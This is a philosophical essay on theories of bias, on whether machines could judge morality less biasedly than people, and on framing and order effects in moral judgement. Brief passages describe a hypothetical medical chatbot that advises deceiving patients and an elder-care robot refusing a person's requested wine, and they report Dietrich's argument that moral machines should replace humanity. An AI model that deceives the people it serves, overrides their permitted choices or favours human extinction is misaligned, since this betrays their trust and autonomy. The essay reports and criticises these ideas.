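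Symmetry, the idea of treating like cases alike, connects the two senses. A fair coin favours neither face. An unbiased admissions office gives equally qualified applicants the same chance whatever their race. Yet symmetry is not always a genuine norm. In the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey standing midway between two identical bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A donkey that always went left would systematically break the symmetry and be better off. Johnson points out that this is also a case of underdetermination, since the features of the bales don't settle the choice, and that the two theories are close here.

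Symmetry cannot supply the missing moral norm, however, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews insists that the real requirement is to treat *relevantly* similar cases in relevantly similar ways. A university doesn't show bias merely by preferring better-qualified applicants. When a hospital ranks patients for a liver, whether a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same prognosis are relevantly similar depends on whether age is morally relevant. Someone has to decide that before using symmetry to judge the ranking biased.

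Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The American football player Forrest Gregg said that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated all his players the same, like dogs. If that was true, Lombardi was not biased, though he may have been what Kelly calls an "unbiased jerk". The reviewer finds it puzzling that Kelly can use this phrase, because someone who is rude to everybody departs systematically from a norm of respect and so ought to be biased by Kelly's own definition.

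### The consistently incompetent referee

The same difficulty arises for ordinary mistakes. Johnson imagines always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle", and Kelly himself mentions people who make a systematic mistake in long division. The reviewer adds people who regularly reason that since rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, it must have rained. These mistakes all depart systematically from a standard, but few people would call them biases.

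The reviewer's most instructive example comes from basketball. When an attacker with the ball runs into a defender, the foul may be on the attacker ("charging") or, if the defender stepped sideways into the way, on the defender ("blocking"). Kelly describes an incompetent referee who makes these calls at random. On his account, this referee is not biased, because random errors are not systematic. The reviewer imagines a referee who always calls charging, even when the defender stepped across, and does so equally often against both teams. These errors are systematic, so Kelly's definition makes this referee biased, but the reviewer thinks the referee is merely bad at the job.

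Kelly replies that he is offering an "explication", the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that is more useful in theory. An explication may depart from ordinary use of the word at the margins. The reviewer answers that errors of logic are not marginal. Kelly could hardly say that the rules of logic are mere standards, like the standard for a fair coin, because we criticise people for invalid arguments, and that kind of criticism is supposed to mark the pejorative sense.

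The reviewer is right about long division and pronunciation, where no one gains or loses from the pattern of error. The referee's case is less clear. The calls treat the two teams alike but not attackers and defenders, and a coach whose team relies on driving at the basket might well complain of a bias towards the defence. Whether a consistent error looks like bias or incompetence seems to depend partly on which groups are compared and whether the difference between them ought to matter.

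A similar choice arises with moral judgement. Suppose a medical chatbot advises deceiving any patient whenever the truth would be inconvenient, while a human doctor deceives only poor patients. The chatbot departs systematically from a norm of honesty, which is a moral bias on Kelly's definition. In ordinary speech, people would more likely say that the chatbot has bad moral views and that the doctor is biased. The chatbot would recommend more wrongful deception than the doctor practises, but without favouring anyone. The claim that machines have less moral bias than people is therefore ambiguous unless its author says whether "bias" means any systematic moral error or only favouritism.

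Even when people agree about morality, it can be hard to say which norm is genuine. People once believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer holds that they were mistaken but not biased, because the norm for belief is to follow the evidence, and that Kelly is wrong to treat truth as a further norm. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that a person's social environment can make them biased even if everything inside their head is working perfectly. A model that learns perfectly from skewed arrest records is in a similar position. On the reviewer's view, the fault lies in the records and the model is unbiased, while on Kelly's view the model can still be biased.

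### The exchange of 2025

In December 2025, *Philosophical Studies* published Kelly's replies to comments by Johnson, Selim Berker and Daniel Greco on his book. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues that the distinction between two senses of "bias" does not protect Kelly's account from counterexamples. Berker also doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense.

If Berker is right, then statisticians and engineers who speak of harmless biases are using the word loosely, and every real charge of bias is a criticism. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that all such uses are misuses. The word's history gives him some support. In an extract from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, he traces the relevant uses of "bias" to lawn bowling, where makers weighted one side of each ball so that it would curve. This bias was deliberate and made the game more interesting.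 A word's origin doesn't fix its present meaning, but the neutral use is hardly a recent invention of statisticians.

Kelly objects to Johnson that many typical biases have little to do with underdetermination, a worry she acknowledges in her own survey. People with a confirmation bias keep a belief when the evidence has turned against it, and people with a status quo bias keep an existing arrangement when a better one is available. Neither group is choosing between equally good options. Johnson suggests that a defender of the functional account could reply that these biases developed from capacities that do resolve underdetermination, even if they now operate where the evidence is clear. She concedes that it is hard to identify the problems they evolved to solve.

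That concession weakens the functional account, because almost any mental habit might have had such an origin. Mary's case is also a problem for it. If her grades are outstanding, the evidence settles the question of her ability, and Mr. T is wrong to ignore it. Kelly's account describes this more naturally. The functional account does better with the light-from-above assumption and with learning algorithms, where the evidence is incomplete and no one is doing anything wrong. Neither theory may cover everything people call bias, and Johnson leaves open whether biases form a single natural kind.

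### Why each side calls the other biased

On Kelly's account, a biased system departs systematically from a genuine norm, so people who disagree about the norm can disagree about whether a system is biased. Suppose a system for allocating scarce livers gives extra points to younger patients. Ana thinks the young have a stronger claim because they have had less of their lives, while Ben thinks age is irrelevant. Ben would call the system biased against the old. Ana would not, but if the hospital removed the points, she would have the same grounds for calling it biased against the young. Neither needs to know how the system works, because each charge follows from their moral views and the pattern of the system's decisions.

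Kelly calls this the perspectival character of bias attributions. He compares it to the position of a religious student who believes one faith's doctrines but is reluctant to say that people of other faiths are mistaken. That position is unstable because believing a doctrine commits the student to thinking that incompatible doctrines are false. Similarly, someone with firm political views will tend to see opponents as biased, even when those opponents are equally intelligent and have the same evidence. According to Kelly, in many disagreements we are rationally required to see the other side as biased, even if we know nothing about how they reached their views. Not every disagreement requires this, since a single difference of opinion may be an isolated error.

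Philosophers also follow this pattern. Ballantyne (2015) describes how Hilary Putnam, in a political disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, attributed Nozick's error to a "complex of emotions and judgments" that blocked a certain kind of sensitivity. Putnam kept his own views, at least partly because he regarded Nozick as biased. Nozick might have said the same about Putnam. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024), Kelly uses the account to explain why people accused of bias so often reply, "you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!"

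It also explains the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. People judge their own judgements by their own norms, and usually find that they meet them. Kelly claims that even God could not have made creatures who reliably detect their own biases by introspection, and so the blind spot is not an accident of human psychology. Developers who check a model's moral judgements by whether they seem right are likely to miss any bias they share with the model.

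None of this makes bias relative to the observer. If age really is irrelevant to a patient's claim, Ben is right about the extra points and Ana is wrong, whatever either of them believes. Kelly also thinks that someone who is in fact unbiased is generally in a better position to hold firm when others disagree. The Notre Dame reviewer disputes this with the story of Truenorth, a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. He points north ten times out of ten after being blindfolded and spun round. The reviewer denies that he knows he is pointing north, or that he is more rational than someone who guesses. Even if the reviewer is too strict about knowledge, Truenorth could not reasonably expect others to follow him before they had seen the results. A person who happens to have the right moral norm may be in the same position, and there is no agreed way to check which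 moral norm is right.

So a charge of moral bias that rests only on a disputed norm adds nothing to the dispute. Ben can't persuade Ana that age is irrelevant by calling the extra points biased, because she will accept that description only if she already agrees with him. The charge is more persuasive when there is independent evidence for it, such as a judge's financial interest in the verdict, or when both sides accept the norm. For example, Ana and Ben can agree that giving points for social standing is biased while still disagreeing about age.

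### What an engineer would have to remove

On the functional account, nobody should follow an instruction to remove all bias from a system, because a learning algorithm can't learn without inductive bias. Something similar is true of the liver system if one extends the account from predictions to priorities. The medical facts alone don't settle who should come first, so a ranking must also depend on other considerations, such as urgency, waiting time or social standing. Removing all of these would leave the hospital with no ranking. The engineer therefore needs a moral norm to pick out the bad biases. The advantage of this way of speaking is that people who disagree about the norm can first agree on how the system behaves.

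On Kelly's account, removing a system's moral bias, in the pejorative sense, means stopping it from departing systematically from what morality requires. The instruction therefore already assumes a moral norm, and an engineer who doesn't know which requirement is meant doesn't yet know what to change. A contested moral view can pass for a technical specification, because "remove the bias" sounds like something no one could oppose. Kelly also allows that norms can conflict, so that rationality or morality may sometimes require a person to be biased. Even a justified charge of bias may therefore not settle whether the bias should be removed.

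Under either theory, someone can call a particular judgement biased without a complete account of morality. Condemning the points for social standing requires only that the one norm they violate be correct. But on Kelly's account that norm must be genuine, so if there are no genuine moral norms, no judgement, human or mechanical, is morally biased in his pejorative sense.

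## Must there be a moral truth before a machine can be less biased than people?

On Kelly's account, moral bias depends on genuine moral norms. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins apply a similar requirement to the philosophers and engineers who hope to build machines that reason about morality better than humans do. The strength of this objection depends on what those philosophers and engineers were claiming, which varies a great deal.

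### The claims under attack

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, the computer scientist James Gips (1991) notes how much utilitarianism demands. On this theory, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so someone about to eat in a restaurant should perhaps send the money to starving children instead. Few people could live like that all the time, but a robot could. Gips wonders whether we would like the consequences.

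What such a robot did would depend on how much it counted each person. Gips writes the value of an outcome as

Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ measures how well person i fares and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while an egoist gives everyone else zero. Perhaps most people, Gips suggests, give more weight to those they know. Suppose a robot can save either its owner's sister or two strangers, and each life saved counts as 1. With equal weights, the strangers win by 2 to 1. If the sister's weight is 3, she wins by 3 to 2. A robot could follow either rule flawlessly, so anyone who calls one of these robots a moral saint already has a view about the weights.

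The philosopher Eric Dietrich makes a much bolder argument in *Homo sapiens 2.0*. He argues that evolution gave people strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, and that these lead to child abuse, racism and rape. He concludes that machines without that history could be morally better than us, and that once we have built them we should let ourselves go extinct. Many scientists dispute the evolutionary explanation of rape, but the argument could rest on the weaker premise that people tend to favour their own kin and group. Dietrich's moral standard is the "Copernican turn", the realisation that one is not the centre of the universe and that other beings matter because they are like oneself. He holds that the further someone takes this thought, the more moral they are. He expects machines to follow it to its conclusion immediately, and to see that slavery is wrong as soon as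 they consider it.

The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson share the diagnosis but not the wish for extinction. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they say that people evolved to favour themselves and their group, which often leads to unethical behaviour. They say engineers can design machines without this bias and teach them to be more ethical, and that such machines might even serve as role models. However, a machine with no evolutionary past can still learn favouritism from records of what people have written or decided.

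The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the narrower claim that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* adds that they need not be perfect to do so. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) considers whether robots could obey international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, as well as soldiers do without having all of a human being's moral faculties.

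### The objection in steps

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection can take the form of a short argument:

1. A machine reasons better about morality than people only if its judgements come closer to a standard of moral correctness.
2. That standard must consist of stance-independent moral truths, which do not depend on anyone's attitudes, desires or beliefs.
3. Such truths do not exist, or people cannot know them, or people cannot agree on what they are.
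4. So nobody is in a position to say that a machine reasons better about morality than people.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are more tentative than this. They call the existence of stance-independent truths a big "if" but don't deny that such truths exist, and they want advocates of moral machines to give better reasons. They attribute the second premise to their opponents, citing quotations from Gips and Dietrich. The premise fits Dietrich better than Gips, who mostly raises questions, and it hardly fits Arkin.

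They add that if a machine discovered moral truths that people had missed, people would have to accept on faith that it was better. That does not follow, since people can often recognise a good argument they could not have found themselves. If a machine pointed out that a hospital had treated two similar patients differently for no reason, the doctors could check. The worry is more serious if the machine gives verdicts without reasons.

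Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that a machine's consistency is a public good only if the moral truths are known in advance. They imagine an autonomous car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. Unlike a chess game, this case has no outcome that everyone would count as a win, so a car that made the same choice every time might only be repeating a mistake.

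Making decisions more consistent improves them if the usual verdict is right, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Suppose 70 percent of doctors would refuse a certain kind of patient a liver, and a machine replaces them and refuses every such patient. The share of correct decisions rises from 70 to 100 percent if refusal is correct, and falls from 30 percent to zero if it is wrong. A hospital with no idea whether the usual verdict is right therefore has no reason to expect the machine to make fewer mistakes.

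Consistency helps more when the judgement is a score. If the doctors' priority scores scatter around an average, a machine that always gives that average has the same bias but no variance, so its mean squared error is lower whatever the right score is. Patients may also value consistency for itself, because their treatment would no longer depend on which doctor they saw. But one fault in a machine can affect every decision it makes. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the response by Poulsen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which changing less than one line of code made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive.

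### Does the standard have to be stance-independent?

The second premise does not follow from the first. Something can be better only by some standard, but people can create a standard and still get things wrong by it. Governments wrote the law of war, and a soldier who shoots a prisoner breaks it whatever the soldier thinks. The objection therefore needs a reason why a moral standard could not also depend on human attitudes or choices. Philosophers disagree about whether it could, and their theories allow different standards.

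Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, a hospital that gives company directors extra points toward a liver transplant may violate a norm that would hold even if the whole country approved of the points. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that moral truths of this kind cannot depend on human needs either, which is too strict. Most realists would agree that whether a patient should get morphine depends on whether the patient is in pain, but would deny that it depends on whether anyone approves.

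Moral sceptics, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the term, accept that there are moral truths but think that people cannot know them. If they are right, a machine's moral judgments might be closer to the truth than those of its makers, but nobody could know whether they were.

Error theorists hold that moral claims try to describe moral facts and that there are no such facts. If they are right, any claim that a machine is morally better or worse than people is false. But an error theorist can still compare machines and people by other standards. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who defended error theory in 1977, pointed out that the judges at a sheepdog trial can apply their standards correctly or incorrectly, even though people made the standards up. Likewise, an error theorist can say that a robot obeys the law of war more reliably than soldiers do.

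Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false relative to the outlook of a society or a person. This makes the standard easier to find, but the same machine could be less biased than people by one society's standard and more biased by another's. If the standard is whatever a society accepts, the first people in a slaveholding society to condemn slavery were mistaken, which most philosophers find hard to believe.

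Constructivists hold that moral truths result from a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. In John Rawls's version, principles of justice are those that people would choose without knowing their position in society. People who did not know whether they would be directors or cleaners would have little reason to give directors priority for a liver transplant. This standard depends on what people would choose, so it isn't stance-independent, but a whole society can still fail to meet it. The Andersons think that asking how machines should treat us has a similar effect to Rawls's thought experiment, because it turns our attention away from how we can each improve our own position.

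Of these theories, only error theory leaves no moral standard. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss realism, error theory and scepticism, but not relativism or constructivism. On either of those two theories, a machine could be morally better even if there were no stance-independent moral truths. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore need to argue against both to support their second premise.

Arkin's claim becomes easier to test, but also weaker, if "more ethical" means "more compliant with humanitarian law", a standard that people have made. If the law allowed an army to destroy a village for a trivial advantage, a robot that did so would comply, but a soldier who refused would be the better moral agent. To conclude that a more lawful robot is more ethical, Arkin needs the further premise that the law of war is morally sound, at least in the cases where robots and soldiers behave differently.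 That is a moral premise, though many people who disagree about moral theory would accept it.

Formosa and Ryan give an example that they say requires no moral realism. A human driver and a self-driving car each have a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the car's occupant, and hitting a child. The human can only act on instinct, while the car may have time to weigh the moral considerations. Since it is better to weigh them before making a life-and-death decision, the car could act morally better than the human.

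Formosa and Ryan are right that one needn't be a moral realist to accept that weighing the considerations is better, since a constructivist or a relativist could accept it too. But this is itself a moral claim, and it isn't true of every car. A car that carefully compared the social standing of its passenger and the child would deliberate more than a startled driver, and might well do worse. The car has to weigh the right considerations, so Formosa and Ryan still need a standard for identifying them.

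### If there is no moral standard

The objection's third premise combines three different complaints. The most radical is that no standard of moral correctness exists. In that case, no machine is less morally biased than people, but only because no person or algorithm is morally biased at all. Statistical bias would remain, so ProPublica could still have shown that COMPAS had unequal error rates, but not that they were unfair. An error theorist can accept all this, but anyone else would have to give up a lot to refute Dietrich this way.

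Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also make claims that are at least partly moral judgements. They warn that "moral" robots invite people into a deceptive relationship and that relying on machines could cause an undesirable loss of moral skill, and they want a moratorium on selling such robots. They also cite psychological research as showing that irrelevant features of a situation deeply influence human moral judgement, and calling a feature irrelevant requires a standard of what ought to matter.

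Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that these features are irrelevant by people's own standards, whether or not there is a moral truth. That is reasonable, but their opponents can use the same argument. If someone's judgement of a stranger changes with a feature that the person agrees should make no difference, then by that person's standard a machine that ignored the feature would be less biased. Researchers can look for such changes without first knowing the right verdict. They could also say that they are only shifting the burden of proof, so that people who want to sell a moral machine must defend the standard they use, but then anyone who calls a machine morally biased must defend their standard too.

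### If nobody knows the standard

A less radical complaint is that moral truths may exist but nobody knows what they are. A hospital might then own a machine with less moral bias than its doctors and have no reason to believe that it does. The obvious answer is that people know some moral truths without knowing all of them. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, says scepticism is out of place here because few of us would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction. He regards this consensus as a minimal body of knowledge that machines should share with us.

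A moral consensus can be wrong, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. But a sceptic who denies that anyone knows that slavery is wrong must rely on philosophical premises, and most people will be less sure of those premises than they are that slavery is wrong.

Rosas also points out that people often act badly because of temptation rather than ignorance. They know the norms but favour themselves, their relatives or their group. A doctor may believe that everyone should wait their turn and still move a cousin up the list. A machine that followed the doctor's own rule would be less biased by a standard the doctor already accepts, so nobody would have to assume it was better. This reply doesn't depend on moral realism, but it can't be used to identify a bias that the doctor sincerely endorses.

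Erica Neely, also writing in the joint response, objects that it is unreasonable to make machines wait for definitively correct principles when nobody asks this of people. People have to act now, and so will machines. Her argument is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it doesn't show that machines are superior. Neely expects them to be in the same position as people, though perhaps better at keeping all the factors in mind.

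The Andersons' method builds on what people do agree about. They start with cases in which applied ethicists find the right action clear, and describe each case by its conflicting duties, such as respecting a patient's choice and preventing harm. A program then looks for a principle that fits the ethicists' verdicts, and a machine applies that principle to new cases in the same field. Where there is no consensus on the right behaviour, the Andersons would not let machines act autonomously. According to Formosa and Ryan, the Andersons claim that the method has already produced a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before.

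On this approach, calling a machine less biased than people means that it comes closer than most people do to the settled judgements of ethicists. That claim is meaningful, and the Andersons could test it. But a machine could meet this standard and still share any bias that ethicists have in common. The method may correct some of ethicists' mistakes, because stating a principle can reveal that two of their verdicts are inconsistent, but it cannot show which one to give up.

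Adam Poulsen, who works on robots that care for elderly people, proposes giving robots "limited moral freedom" for as long as people lack absolute moral truths. Designers would program in what they now consider certain, put safety first, and let the robot make moral decisions only in situations chosen beforehand. Within those limits, the robot would adapt to the values of the person it looked after, for example by noticing that someone valued company highly. Poulsen would not give this freedom to a surgical robot, because an ethical decision that interrupted the operation might injure the patient.

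An example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggests that there may be less agreement than these proposals require. An elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Replying in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the Andersons would have the robot consult the doctor's instructions, which might mean refusing the wine and calling the doctor. Poulsen puts wellbeing ahead of pleasure. Neely thinks that a robot responsible for the person's health should probably refuse, but that one built only to fetch things should bring the wine. Neely also thinks that in palliative care the person's enjoyment might matter more than their health. Formosa and Ryan, discussing almost the same case, say that a human relative should usually bring the drink, because we do not normally override other people's choices to improve their health.

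These authors disagree even though they all support research on artificial moral agents and nobody's life is obviously at stake. Some of their disagreement might disappear if they had the same facts about the patient, but they also seem to weigh health against choice differently. If ethicists in general were as divided, the Andersons' rule would stop the robot from deciding about the wine by itself.

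Machines might also help people discover moral truths. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that scientists and philosophers correct individual prejudices by comparing many people's views, but that this cannot remove a bias that all humans share. Removing that kind of bias requires a non-human viewpoint. An artificial agent with values of its own could supply one, even if it reasoned no better about morality than we do. Gudmunsen doubts that ordinary design would make a machine independent enough, and would rather let artificial agents evolve.

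Dietrich and the Andersons blame human favouritism on evolution, so they might expect evolved machines to have favourites too. Gudmunsen can accept this, because comparing machines with humans is useful if their biases differ. If humans and machines disagreed about whether a patient's age matters, that would be a reason to re-examine a belief that all humans had taken for granted, although it would not show who was mistaken.

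### If people reject the standard

The remaining objection is that even if some people know a correct moral standard, they aren't entitled to apply it to those who reject it. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite, argues against building artificial moral agents because people will never all agree on an ethical theory for them. Formosa and Ryan reply that disagreement makes these machines harder to build but doesn't rule out ever building them. On every plausible ethical theory, killing people purely for fun is wrong, and there is broad though not universal agreement about the rules of war and medical ethics. People still have to make decisions where they disagree.

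This reply conflicts with the Andersons' rule in the case of self-driving cars. The rule forbids machines to act autonomously wherever ethicists disagree, and a crash leaves no time to hand the decision to a human, so the rule would keep the cars off the road. Formosa and Ryan believe that such cars could save thousands of lives a year, and that a dispute about rare crashes does not justify giving that up. They leave open whether the owner, the manufacturer or a regulator should choose the car's ethical settings.

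A pedestrian who rejects the chosen setting may be entitled to a justification, even if the setting is correct. But that entitlement concerns what people owe each other when they disagree, not whose judgement is biased. Slaveholders rejected the abolitionists' standard, but this did not make the abolitionists' judgement of slavery any more biased.

### How much morality a comparison needs

The objection works better against sweeping claims than narrow ones. Condemning the points for social standing takes only one norm, but saying that machines are better moral reasoners than people requires comparing them across many kinds of cases and deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. If a chatbot favours nobody but deceives more patients than doctors do, knowing that favouritism and deception are both wrong doesn't settle whether it is better overall.

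Some dilemmas may have no better answer. Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues on an experiment in which a minimally ethical robot faced a balanced dilemma, and concludes that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. That robot was very simple, so the experiment is little evidence about more capable machines. But if two people are in equal danger, only one can survive, and nothing else distinguishes them, neither choice is closer to the correct answer, so no reasoner can choose better than another.

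Even Dietrich does not think that moral superiority requires a complete moral theory. He predicts in *After The Humans Are Gone* that the machines will be far more moral than we are and still not know whether morality lies in the ends people achieve or in the acts themselves. People can condemn slavery on either view, so that ignorance wouldn't matter much there. It matters more to the proposal that humanity should die out, because someone might accept that the world would be better without us and still think it wrong to bring that about. The Copernican turn doesn't settle the matter in Dietrich's favour either, because if the hopes and fears of others matter, then so do those of the humans whom the machines would replace.

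## Which moral biases can be found without knowing the right answer?

An observer who doesn't know the right answer to a moral question can sometimes still show that a judge (any person, committee or program that gives moral verdicts) has made a mistake. The observer presents two cases that differ only in a feature that should make no moral difference, and checks whether the verdict changes. Psychologists have run these invariance tests on people since at least the early 1980s, and researchers now run them on language models.

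### How an invariance test works

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee must decide whether it would be wrong to refuse a patient a liver transplant. A researcher prepares two versions of the patient's file that differ only in one feature, d, here the typeface. The irrelevance premise is that d should make no moral difference. If this premise is true, refusing the patient is wrong in both versions or in neither. A committee that calls the refusal wrong in one version and acceptable in the other has therefore made at least one mistake, though the test doesn't show which verdict is mistaken.

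The verdicts conflict only indirectly, since they concern different files. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, explains that anyone who makes a moral judgement is implicitly committed to the same judgement about every case that is alike in all morally relevant respects. At least one of the verdicts must therefore be wrong, just as at least one team at the shooting range must have missed if both aimed at the same hidden bull's-eye and their clusters landed far apart.

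Suppose the committee judges 100 such pairs and its verdict flips in 30 of them. Each flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. In each of the other 70 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so as many as 170 verdicts could be wrong in total.

| Pairs that flip, out of 100 | Fewest wrong verdicts, out of 200 | Most wrong verdicts, out of 200 |
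|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 (15%) | 170 (85%) |
| 10 | 10 (5%) | 190 (95%) |
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 200 (100%) |

A committee with 10 flips may still make more errors than one with 30. The 5 percent figure is only a lower bound, so the more consistent committee could be wrong 190 times while the other is wrong 30 times. A committee that never flips could be wrong every time. In general, if a judge flips in f of n pairs, the share of wrong verdicts lies between f/2n and 1 − f/2n, so greater consistency widens the range of possible error rates.

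This arithmetic assumes a yes-or-no question with one right answer. If two patients have equally strong claims to a liver, a committee that picks a different one each time a researcher asks has made no moral mistake.

Flips must also tend to favour the same side to count as evidence of bias. If 15 of the 30 flips favour one typeface and 15 favour the other, they may be noise. If all 30 favour one typeface, the typeface is probably influencing the committee systematically.

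The test works for scores too. Let θ be the right score, which nobody knows, and let A and B be the judge's average scores for the two versions. The biases are A − θ and B − θ, and the difference between them is

(A − θ) − (B − θ) = A − B

The unknown θ cancels out, so a researcher can measure the difference between two biases without knowing either. If the averages are one point apart, at least one of them must differ from θ by half a point or more.

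### Wording and order

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the safe programme would save 200 people, while the riskier one had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, while the riskier one had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same in both descriptions, but 72 percent chose the safe one when they read about lives saved and 22 percent did when they read about deaths, as McDonald, Graves and colleagues recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021).

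Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they then looked for conditions that would protect philosophers from such effects, comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On problems like the one about the disease, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the risky option when the text described deaths and 32 percent when it described lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 percent of the others.

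The participants also judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it to a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone stops it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Participants rated these acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. People who judged Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, while people who had just judged Push or a similar case with a trapdoor rated it 4.2, so the order moved the average from the good side of the scale to the bad side. If there is a right rating, at least one of those averages must be off by half a point or more.

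Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long, but the effects were no smaller. Philosophers who said they had expertise or stable opinions on these problems did no better. Among 99 ethics specialists, 26 percent gave both trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

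It is less clear whether order affects support for general principles. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers who read the side-effect cases first endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who read them last. In the later study, the order of the trolley cases made no detectable difference to philosophers' support for this principle.

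Similar effects occur in legal decisions. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) asked members of the public to imagine they were judges. A patient with multiple sclerosis wanted to end his life in hospital so that his organs could save two people, and he and the hospital asked the court whether this would be lawful. When participants considered this application first, 61 of 98 granted it. When they had already considered the same request from a patient with depression, 39 of 101 did. Order might affect experienced judges less. But courts often follow earlier decisions, so if order does influence judges, the law could depend partly on which case came first.

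The way a moral question is asked can change people's answers. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but those who rated them side by side rated the indirect killing as worse.

### How often do verdicts change?

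The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from such findings that moral intuitions are too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that most judgements don't shift. She illustrates her method with an experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man selling a car lies about a likely defect. Participants read one version where the buyer is a stranger and another where she is a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88 percent judged the lie to the friend worse, compared with 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference that 78 percent of people would have judged the same way in either order. Across the studies that found an effect, an average of 80 percent of judgements didn't shift.

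McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. In one order, 88 percent said that lying to the friend was worse and 12 percent denied it. Suppose all of that 12 percent would have affirmed it in the other order. Then 34 percent would have to shift the opposite way to bring the total down to 66, and 46 percent would shift in all. The experiment is compatible with any figure from 22 to 46 percent. To find the actual figure, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

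Demaree-Cotton calls the judgements in these studies roughly 80 percent reliable, but that doesn't mean 80 percent are correct. If 20 of 100 pairs flip, between 10 and 90 percent of the verdicts are wrong. Her reply still counts against Sinnott-Armstrong, because he has to show that framing causes too many errors, and a minimum of 10 percent may not be enough. She also points out that many of the experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions. But the order of the cases had no detectable effect on whether people thought it acceptable to push a man in front of the trolley.

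The largest body of evidence is McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis of 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on wordings that stress gains or losses. Among experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was half a standard deviation. If opinion is evenly divided overall, that is roughly the difference between 60 percent agreement under one wording and 40 percent under the other. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 55 percent against 45. More than four-fifths of the results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so the average is weak evidence about promises, theft or discrimination. Demaree-Cotton leaves the original problem out of her survey of moral judgements because participants are asked which programme they favour.

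Framing effects on moral judgement seem to be real. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts them with the once popular idea that sitting at a dirty desk could transform someone's moral judgements, which later experiments failed to support. Counting only reversed judgements can miss part of the effect, since framing may change how strongly someone holds a view without reversing it. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that these changes in strength are enough to cause a problem for moral philosophers who rely on intuitions.

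The acceptable amount of instability depends on the stakes. A 10 percent error rate may be tolerable in a discussion of trolley problems but not in a hospital deciding who gets a liver. Psychologists can estimate the rate, but deciding what rate is acceptable takes a further moral judgement.

### The irrelevance premise

Demaree-Cotton notes that the idea of a mere "frame" depends on assumptions about what matters morally. Someone can run an invariance test without knowing whether flipping the switch is wrong, but they must know that the tested feature has no bearing on whether it is wrong, which is also a moral claim. For typeface or the order of cases, people with very different moral views can accept that claim, since no familiar moral theory makes the wrongness of killing depend on what the judge read a minute earlier.

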